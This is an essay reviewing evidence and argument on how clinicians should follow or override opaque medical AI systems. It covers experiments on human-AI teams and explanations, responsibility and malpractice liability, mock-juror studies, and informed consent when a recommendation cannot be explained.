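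Those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published a new analysis limited to generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the studies and extracted the figures, and the team checked samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The older pattern therefore seems to hold for newer systems, although the results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Buijsman's proposal to give opaque systems limited roles.

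### Clinicians at work

Most clinical trials of AI compare clinicians who use it with clinicians who don't. The MASAI trial and the study of clinics in Nairobi both did this and found benefits. But neither tested the software alone, so they don't show whether the clinicians made its results better or worse. The EchoNext comparison did include the system alone, and cardiologists who saw its score did worse than the system.

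More help does not always improve readings, either. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study at the Technical University of Munich in which five radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. The sessions were 14 days apart so that the radiologists would remember less. None of the tools consistently made them more accurate, and some led to more false alarms. All five radiologists had at most six years' experience, so more experienced specialists might respond differently.

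Supervisors may also lose the skill they need for checking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

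The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it undermines supervision in a way that a short trial would miss. Suppose the clinician in the first example slips from 80% to 70% accuracy after relying on the system for some years. She could then catch at most seven of the system's ten errors, and she would be right in only 21% of their disagreements, down from 31%.

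### Do explanations help people override correctly?

An explanation could give the clinician a way to recognise the system's mistakes. The best-known result supporting this comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All the radiologists saw a system's score for each image, and about half also saw a saliency map, also called a heat map.

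The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: images with lesions that people classified correctly, and images without lesions that they classified correctly. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. The system alone reached 82.2%.

The radiologists with heat maps followed 82.1% of the system's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7%. They did better overall because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Heat maps did not make the radiologists more likely to overrule wrong predictions, although Hatherley and colleagues cite the study as showing that they had this effect on experts.

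Balanced accuracy also hides how often the radiologists disagreed with the system for no good reason. The published figures imply roughly these results for each set of 50 X-rays:

| | Lesions missed | False alarms | Images classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System alone | 2 | 3 | 45 (90%) |
| Radiologists with score | 0.7 | 14 | 35.5 (71%) |
| Radiologists with score and heat map | 0.7 | 10 | 39.5 (79%) |

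Counting every mistake equally, both groups of radiologists did much worse than the system. With the score alone, fewer than one in five of their overrides was correct. With the heat map, about one in four was. Yet they missed fewer lesions, which may be what their patients would want. Compared with the system alone, the radiologists with heat maps avoided about 1.3 missed lesions at the cost of about 7 extra false alarms. Their caution was therefore worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. For those without heat maps, it would have to be about eight times as bad. (A hospital might also reduce missed lesions by making the system itself more cautious, without involving a radiologist.)

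In the same paper, Senoner and colleagues report a clearer success for explanations. They asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find faults in pictures of circuit boards. With heat maps, the workers' balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, slightly above the system's 95.6%. They followed more of the system's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%). Each image appeared beside a picture of a faultless board, so when the heat map marked a spot, the workers could compare the two pictures and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion, so a heat map shows her where to look but doesn't give her an easy way to check.

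Heat maps did little to help clinicians when the model was biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which rated every patient over 80 as likely to have pneumonia. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't recognize this as a sign that the advice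 was unreliable.

In the earlier study, explanations added 1.5 points when the model was sound, compared with 4.7 in Senoner's. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased models in the earlier study made clinicians trust all the advice less. That may partly explain the smaller gain, but it hardly supports using explanations as a safeguard, because a hospital wants them most when it doesn't know whether its model is biased.

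Experiments with lay people show a similar pattern. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had counted for or against a review, participants who were wrong switched to the system's correct answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% without the highlighting. They kept their own correct answers about as often either way. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) summarises an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

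Language models can explain their outputs in fluent sentences instead of coloured patches, but the newest results on whether such explanations help are mixed. The 2026 analysis of generative AI found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but presents this as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations directly. They slightly increased how often participants made the right choice about whether to follow the advice. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. As with the radiologists, the explanations made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

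Some kinds of help seem to make errors easier to see. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used a system's explanations tended to rely on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

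Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that explanations reduced over-reliance in experiments with mazes. Someone who sees the proposed route through a maze can trace it to check whether it runs into a wall. Buijsman also cites a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers came to rely on it heavily, and kept doing so after the researchers made it less accurate. Those who also saw explanations relied on it less from the start.

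Telling people how often a system is right may help them more than showing them heat maps of what influenced its output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that accuracy information did more than heat maps to help participants recognise when the system's judgement was better than their own. A clinician who knew a system's accuracy for different groups of patients could override it for the groups where she does better and defer to it for the rest, without needing any single output explained.

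A hospital can measure whether this kind of help works by recording each override and later checking, with a scan or another test, which were correct. It would also need to test some cases where the clinician agreed with the system, because otherwise it would miss the errors they both made.

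## Who is responsible when a professional follows or overrides the system

A record of overrides can tell a hospital how well its doctors choose, but a patient who has come to harm wants to know who answers for one decision. Suppose a radiologist and an opaque system disagree about a scan, and the system is right more often than she is. She can follow it or override it, and the patient may do well or badly:

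| | Patient does well | Patient comes to harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She follows the system | Nobody is likely to complain, even if she barely looked at the scan | The system's record partly excuses her, but the law usually treats the decision as hers |
| She overrides the system | Nobody is likely to complain, even if she had no good reason | She must explain why she rejected the output, which the patient's lawyer can use against her |

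Her duty is the same in both columns because it depends on what she knew and could have found out at the time. If she dismisses a warning because she wants to go home, she has failed in her duty even if the warning was false. Blame and lawsuits mostly follow harm, but harm doesn't prove that she did anything wrong. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English law holds doctors liable for unreasonable choices, not for every choice that turns out badly.

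### Is there a duty to defer?

If the radiologist knows the system is more accurate, following it may seem the only reasonable choice. Bjerring and Busch reach roughly this conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* by considering how doctors treat human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is right more often. If a system outperforms the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should treat it as the expert and adopt its verdict.

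Bjerring and Busch call this obligation *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. They say it might be outweighed by practical know-how that nobody can build into a system, or by a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care. They also think the obligation conflicts with the ideal of doctors and patients deciding together.

Their argument concerns future systems that have more of the relevant evidence than any doctor, but current systems often have less. In one eye disease study they cite, a network made the wrong referral recommendation in 5.5% of cases, while the two best specialists did so in 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap between the network and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also read the patients' histories and notes.

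*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) develops this objection with an imaginary case. A 75-year-old woman has a small blood clot in her lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Her doctor would rather monitor her without drugs, because the patient is stable and bad experiences have made her afraid of bleeding. Medical guidelines do not settle which treatment is better. The doctor might reconsider and choose a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the system had first proposed.

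The case is a good objection to deferring to the system about treatment, where the patient's fears help determine which choice is right. It is a weaker objection for diagnosis, because her fear of bleeding doesn't affect whether she has a clot. A doctor's hunch about a patient also doesn't always outweigh a system's better record. In Senoner and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, most of the radiologists' overrides were mistaken. A doctor has a good reason to override the system if she has information that it lacked and that is relevant to the question it answered.

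Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, worry more about how deferring affects the doctor's own standing. They imagine a dermatologist and a system that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. She can't tell how much weight to give the system's answer without knowing how the system reached it. They accept that deferring may seem reasonable, since the developers probably trained the system on the opinions of several experts. But if she gives up a diagnosis she can defend for one she can't, she loses some of her authority as an expert, and it becomes less clear what she is responsible for.

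### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a way for doctors to use accurate systems without having to defer to them. Two doctors who disagree can give each other reasons, and one may persuade the other. A doctor can't argue with a system in this way, but she can't responsibly ignore its output either. Kempt and Nagel would therefore let her treat the output as confirmation if it matches her own judgment, and require her to consult another doctor if it doesn't.

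They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis from a doctor's own and dies before anyone can ask him why. They think she shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. She would still have good reason to order another test. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that a doctor who sees the system's answer first may construct a diagnosis to fit it.

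The rule can also make decisions more accurate. Take the earlier example, in which the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the doctor in 80 and both in 72. Suppose that a second doctor is also right 80% of the time, that everyone's errors are independent, and that the second doctor settles every disagreement. The expected number of right decisions is

72 + 0.8 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 92.8

That beats the 90 she would get right by always deferring, but it requires 26 extra consultations. Doctors with similar training also tend to make similar mistakes. If the second doctor shares half of the first one's errors, only 88 decisions are right. Even if their errors are independent, always deferring does better once the system is right more than about 94% of the time.

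Pozzi and colleagues add that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait for a second opinion, and that the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor has to justify her diagnosis even when the system agrees with it, because she and the system may both be wrong.

### Responsible for the decision, or only for relying?

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. If he had never used the system, he would have stood by his correct opinion.

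Philosophers usually say that people are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces both conditions to Aristotle, and adds that ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. The radiologist had control, because he could have recommended the biopsy anyway. But he had no way of knowing that this was one of the system's rare mistakes.

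The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. In his example, hospital staff who use a computer to allocate scarce treatment by lottery are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that this computer only carries out a decision that people have already made, while the radiologist used the system to work out what to decide. They hold him responsible for his own part, but think there is also a *responsibility gap*, meaning that some responsibility for the error belongs to nobody, partly because no one could have predicted which patients the system would get wrong.

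He was himself responsible for checking whether the developers had tested the system on tumours like this one and whether it had known faults, and for deciding what to do about the remaining doubt. If he is right in 31% of his disagreements with the system, as in the earlier example, there is very roughly a 31% chance that the tumour is malignant, depending on how common such tumours are. That is a reason both to accept "benign" as the likelier answer and to recommend a biopsy. Even if he had a duty to defer to the system on the diagnosis, it would not have required him to skip the biopsy.

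He is therefore responsible for relying on the system and for what he did with its answer, but not in the usual way for the diagnosis. If a colleague had told him the tumour was benign, he could have asked her why, and she would have shared the responsibility. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that with an algorithm, the clinician keeps the responsibility for a conclusion that depends heavily on something nobody can inspect. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that people can use opaque systems accountably without explanations. That is plausible for the choice to rely on the system, which the radiologist can defend by citing the system's record, but less so if the patient's family is owed a reason specific to this tumour.

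### What malpractice law expects

American malpractice law traditionally asks whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that doctors normally have, though some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen used an example to show how the traditional test could discourage doctors from following AI. A system recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. If her doctor gives that dose and it harms her, he may be liable because he departed from usual practice. If he gives the usual dose, following custom protects him from liability, even if the unusual dose would have worked better.

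Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that malpractice law may lead doctors to rely too much on machines once the machines clearly outperform them. If using such a system becomes part of the standard of care, a doctor who ignores it risks a lawsuit. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, a doctor may already be liable for disregarding available information if she rejects a right recommendation, as well as for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong one.

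English law also starts from what doctors normally do. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their method. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that such opinion must have a logical basis. So a doctor who refuses a useful new technology can't defend herself merely by showing that her colleagues refuse it too.

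Berz argues that a system's better record does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. The legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and a system that performs well on average may perform poorly for patients like the doctor's. On Berz's account, doctors have a duty to rely on a system only if an institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge whether it suits the patient. That information must include some means of interpreting individual outputs, which is more than London requires.

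Official guidance mostly protects a doctor's power to override. The American Medical Association recommended in 2024 that, with few exceptions, a person should be able to override an AI model in medical decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules give no guidance on when to override. They also point out that overriding can do harm. In 2015, five people suffered serious injuries on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

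In a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to the harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, and give a reason other than that the system produced it. This recommendation fits the review's evidence on how clinicians work with such systems.

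### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers have tested how people judge imaginary ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used the ovarian cancer example in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and kept the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one of four versions, in which the system recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

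Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and also tested 248 German doctors. German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The average ratings were:

| System's advice | Doctor's response | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
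| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Higher dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives higher dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The doctor in the third row gave standard care, but none of these groups rated him higher than the doctor in the second row, so custom wasn't all that mattered. In the newer study, the difference between the two rows was too small to count as meaningful. Following unusual advice from a system therefore seems less risky for a doctor than Price, Gerke and Cohen feared. All three groups gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who went against both custom and the system. Among Americans, however, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell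 from 1.90 points to 0.71 in three years.

Participants made these judgments in hindsight, so they could infer that the system had been right when the doctor rejected its advice and the patient came to harm. They also heard no expert testimony, which might have changed their minds.

In 2025 a team led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University published a similar experiment about radiologists, with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

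| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist gets a little protection when the system agrees with her, but her position is much worse when it contradicts her. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it is sometimes wrong.

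In the first section's example of a rare disease, only about 15% of the system's flags were right. A radiologist who dismisses one of those flags will usually be correct, but a jury hears only about the case in which she was wrong. To judge whether she acted reasonably, jurors need to know what share of the system's flags are false.

The same researchers then tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan, in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. In both versions, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, close to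 the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

Kempt and Nagel's advice to form an opinion first would also require reading twice. That takes longer, and in this story it didn't help the patient. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. When radiologists defer to AI for this reason, patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

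### Moving liability to hospitals and developers

*From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often name developers and institutions. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a system's harmful result, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

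The case for holding hospitals liable is that they make choices their doctors can't. A hospital buys the system, can test it on local patients, and decides whether radiologists read a scan before or after seeing the output. Berz would make the people who design, approve and endorse a system do more to justify its use, while leaving doctors responsible for their own judgement. The ordinary rule that makes employers liable for their staff doesn't fit well here, because a system is not an employee. A court could instead ask whether the hospital was negligent in choosing and monitoring the system.

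Developers can correct a fault for every hospital at once, which is a good reason to make them liable for it. But patients may struggle to prove that a fault caused their harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* names opacity as one of the main obstacles, since wrong outputs are hard to trace to their cause. Berz thinks existing English law offers a partial remedy, because a court may draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled.

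The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but has since withdrawn it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make some of them easier. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

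Even this may not help a patient harmed when an otherwise good system makes a mistake. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time. If regulators consider a 2.5% error rate acceptable, the system may not be defective, the hospital may have chosen it carefully, and the doctor may have relied on it reasonably. Lang and colleagues want doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to voluntarily accept some responsibility for such harm, although none of them is to blame. That may lead to honest apologies, but an injured patient also needs money, and shouldn't have to depend on someone choosing to pay.

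A compensation fund could pay patients without anyone having to prove fault. If a system's errors seriously harm five people per 10,000 scans, and each needs 200,000 euros, a fee of 100 euros per scan would cover the payments. But a flat fee might give hospitals and developers less reason to prevent errors. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability (2021)*, a commentary on the first juror experiment, notes that liability is likely to influence which systems developers build, which ones hospitals adopt, and whether doctors follow them. The fund could keep some of that influence by charging higher fees for systems and hospitals with worse records.

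## Informed consent when the clinician cannot explain the recommendation

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her. A patient who has no case against her doctor for relying on an AI system may still complain that she agreed to the treatment without knowing what the advice was based on. Philosophers disagree about whether a patient can give informed consent when nobody can explain the recommendation, and lawyers disagree about whether the doctor must tell her that AI was involved.

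### What the patient needs to know

In the early 1960s, American courts began to hold doctors liable for failing to tell patients about the risks and benefits of a treatment. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that most courts expect a doctor to describe the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and its alternatives, including doing nothing, and the risks and benefits of each option.

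About half of US states use a doctor-based standard, under which a doctor must tell the patient what a reasonable doctor would in the same circumstances. The rest use a patient-based standard, under which she must tell him whatever a reasonable person in his position would consider significant. A leading case for the patient-based standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it might paralyse him. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in 2015.

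To win damages in the United States, a patient must also show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that she, or a prudent person in her place, would have refused the treatment knowing of it. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

### A recommendation for surgery

Helen is 45 and has no sign of cancer. An opaque neural network estimates from her mammograms and medical records that she has a 40% chance of developing breast cancer within ten years, and her surgeon recommends removing both breasts to reduce that risk. Helen could instead take a preventive drug or have frequent scans.

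Suppose that the network's risk estimates are accurate, so that 400 of every 1,000 women with her score develop cancer, and that surgery prevents nine in ten of those cancers. If all 1,000 women had the operation, 360 would avoid a cancer and 40 would get one anyway. The other 600 would lose their breasts although they would have stayed free of cancer for those ten years. The surgeon can give Helen all these figures, but there is a good deal that she can't tell her:

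| | The surgeon can truthfully say | The surgeon can't say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operation | What it involves and how often it causes complications | – |
| The risk | That 40% of women with this score develop cancer within ten years | What it is about Helen that raised her score |
| Whether the figure applies to her | Which women the developers tested the network on | Whether something unusual in her records misled it |
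| The alternatives | How well the drug and the scans worked in trials | Whether the drug would prevent the kind of cancer that the network predicts |

The gap in the last row is the most serious, because the law requires doctors to describe the alternatives. Tamoxifen, a common preventive drug, helps prevent cancers that respond to oestrogen but does little against the rest. If Helen's risk came from a known gene, her surgeon might know which kind to expect. With only the score, the surgeon can't tell Helen how good an alternative the drug is unless researchers have tested it on women with high scores.

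She must also not invent a reason. If she noticed nothing on the mammogram until she saw the score, she would mislead Helen by saying that the tissue looks dangerous.

### Can they still decide together?

Bjerring and Busch argue that advice from an opaque AI system conflicts with *patient-centred medicine*, the ideal that doctor and patient share information, deliberate together and reach what its supporters call a "shared mind". They think doctors should normally defer to such a system if it outperforms them. But a doctor who does so can't explain why the system made its recommendation, so the patient can't examine the reasoning and use it to make a rational choice.

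In their example, a network gives a patient, Mary, a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Mary asks why her risk is so high. Her doctor can say that the system analysed data on many people who resemble her and is usually right, but Bjerring and Busch doubt that this would be even minimally informative. In a second version, Mary would prefer hormone treatment, but the network ranks removing both breasts well above it. The doctor can discuss the side effects of each treatment but cannot explain why the network ranked hormone treatment so much lower.

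The second version is more convincing. A woman who learns that 92 of every 100 people with her score develop cancer has learned something important, even if she doesn't know why. But Mary's choice between treatments may depend on why one of them is unlikely to work. If the network rated hormone treatment lower because of an illness she no longer has, she would be giving it up for no good reason.

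Bjerring and Busch anticipate the comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown. They reply that a doctor who prescribes such a drug can at least describe the people in the trials and the results, whereas a network may rely on an incomprehensible mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. Their reply compares how the drug was tested with how the network works. Helen's surgeon can also describe the people in the network's tests, if the developers have published the details.

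Bjerring and Busch have a better point about trust. When a doctor recommends a treatment that nobody fully understands, the patient relies on the doctor's judgement, but if the recommendation comes from an opaque system, both have to rely on the system's record because neither can question its reasoning. They call this a new kind of "epistemic paternalism", although the doctor isn't deliberately withholding anything. They add that the problem is worst in extreme cases like Mary's, where experts can't guess what the system is doing, and that not all patients want to share in decisions.

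Other critics argue that explaining is part of caring for a patient, even when it wouldn't change her decision. A frightening diagnosis is easier to accept, and leaves her with more dignity, if someone can tell her how the doctors reached it. She may also be more likely to keep taking a drug for years, despite its side effects, if she knows why she needs it. These critics would let doctors use an opaque system when they can confirm its answer themselves, or when the patient's outlook is so poor that she has little to lose. Helen's case meets neither condition.

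Much of this care is still possible without an explanation of the score. The surgeon can take time over Helen's questions, and saying "nobody knows" is more respectful than making up a reason. But the surgeon can't tell Helen whether her daughter is likely to share the risk, or whether drinking less would lower it. Helen may want to know these things whatever she decides about the operation.

### Consenting without a mechanism

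Defenders of opaque systems reply that patients already consent to treatments nobody can explain. Hatherley and colleagues, who favour interpretable models, quote the cardiologist Eric Topol's example of electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective for severe depression although doctors don't know how it works. A patient can still make an informed choice about it if she knows how often it helps and what it might do to her memory. Patients also accept advice based partly on a doctor's hunch.

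In their review, Blackman and Veerapen describe the dispute as one between people who think consent requires understanding mechanisms and people who think it requires understanding benefits and harms. They compare opaque AI with *idiopathic* diseases, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling everything else out. In both cases, however, the doctor can say what supports the diagnosis. A patient with idiopathic scarring of the lungs can see the scars on a scan even though nobody knows what caused them, but Helen's surgeon has no comparable evidence to show her.

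*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* argues that a black box does not necessarily deprive patients of the kind of information that consent requires, and proposes a revised form of consent for some uses of AI. The philosopher Sam Director also asks how patients can give informed consent if neither they nor their doctors understand how a system decides (University of Richmond, *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?*, 2025). Director discusses "higher-order" consent. We might apply this to Helen by having her surgeon tell her that nobody can explain the score and ask whether she is willing to decide on that basis. This respects her choice, as long as she can say no and still get good care.

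Patients usually consent to a particular treatment for particular reasons, such as an operation to remove a tumour seen on a scan. Helen's surgeon can likewise tell her, "I recommend this operation because four in ten women with your score develop breast cancer." That reason is true and relevant, and Helen can weigh it against the downsides of the operation. She may decide that a 40% risk is too high to live with, while another woman with the same score may choose scans instead.

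Suppose the surgeon had instead said that Helen's mother and two aunts had breast cancer. That reason would also rest on statistics, and perhaps nobody would know which gene was involved. But Helen could point out that one of the aunts was related only by marriage. She could also have a genetic test, and warn her daughter if it was positive. With the score, she can check her records for mistakes and ask who the score was tested on, but she can't examine the step from her records to the 40%.

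This matters more for an operation than for a scan. Removing both breasts is irreversible, and a healthy woman usually has time to look for other evidence first. If a genetic test reveals a dangerous mutation, Helen will have a reason for surgery that doesn't depend on the network. If further tests find nothing, the surgeon should tell her that the recommendation depends entirely on the score.

Consent is harder if the network recommends surgery without giving a risk figure. As with the cancer drugs discussed earlier, the recommendation already includes a judgment about what matters to the patient, and Helen can't consent to a trade-off without knowing what it is.

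### Must doctors say that they used AI?

A doctor could give Helen the 40% figure without mentioning that it came from AI. Cohen concludes that American law, as it stood in 2020, would generally not hold the doctor liable for this. Doctors form opinions from half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list all of these. If AI is just one more input, a doctor doesn't have to mention it under either standard.

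Cohen tests this conclusion with a doctor who chooses treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know that. But the doctor has no reason to think the toy works, whereas she may have good evidence that an opaque network does. This suggests that doctors should have to disclose their use of AI when they lack such evidence.

Other comparisons favour disclosure more generally. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient agreed to surgery by one doctor, but two of that doctor's colleagues operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them. If a doctor automatically adopts a system's answer, the system has arguably taken her place without the patient's knowledge. Courts have also required doctors to disclose financial interests that might influence their advice, a closer parallel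 if a hospital adopted the system to save money. Cohen finds neither comparison fully persuasive, partly because the surgery cases concern who carries out a treatment rather than who recommends it.

Cohen thinks the case for liability is stronger if the patient asks about AI and the doctor lies, if the system is especially opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if the case involves surgery. Helen's case has three of these features even if she never asks. She would still struggle to win, because she would have to show that an undisclosed risk occurred. The most obvious such risk is that the network was wrong about her, but once her breasts are removed, nobody can find out whether she would have developed cancer. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still consider the law uncertain and suggest building on shared decision-making.

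Some legislatures have begun to settle the matter directly. Since September 2025, a Texas law has required health professionals to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including when they use it to recommend treatment based on a patient's records. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2025, requires clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The California law would not cover Helen's conversation with her surgeon. The Texas law would require the surgeon to mention the network, but not to explain its score.

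Some ethicists doubt that clinicians should have a general duty to disclose their use of AI. Joshua Hatherley argued in 2024 that the usual arguments for such a duty fail, whether they appeal to risk, patients' rights, what patients consider significant, or autonomy. Hatherley also warned that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping those responsible for a badly used system escape blame.

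Spector-Bagdady and London, the same London who defended accurate black boxes, share that worry in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025). They argue that if a hospital has too little evidence that a system is safe, effective and fair, a patient's signed consent doesn't make it acceptable to use. Cohen's rule would require a doctor to disclose a tool she has no good reason to trust, but Spector-Bagdady and London think she shouldn't use it at all.

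On one view, when the evidence for an AI tool is good enough, the need for consent depends on whether patients can choose for themselves to use it or it is a feature of the hospital that affects everyone. A patient can reasonably decide whether to talk to a chatbot about her depression before she sees a therapist. She usually can't opt out of a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records, any more than she can choose how the staff sterilise the operating room. Asking her to consent to the alert would add another page to forms that patients rarely read.

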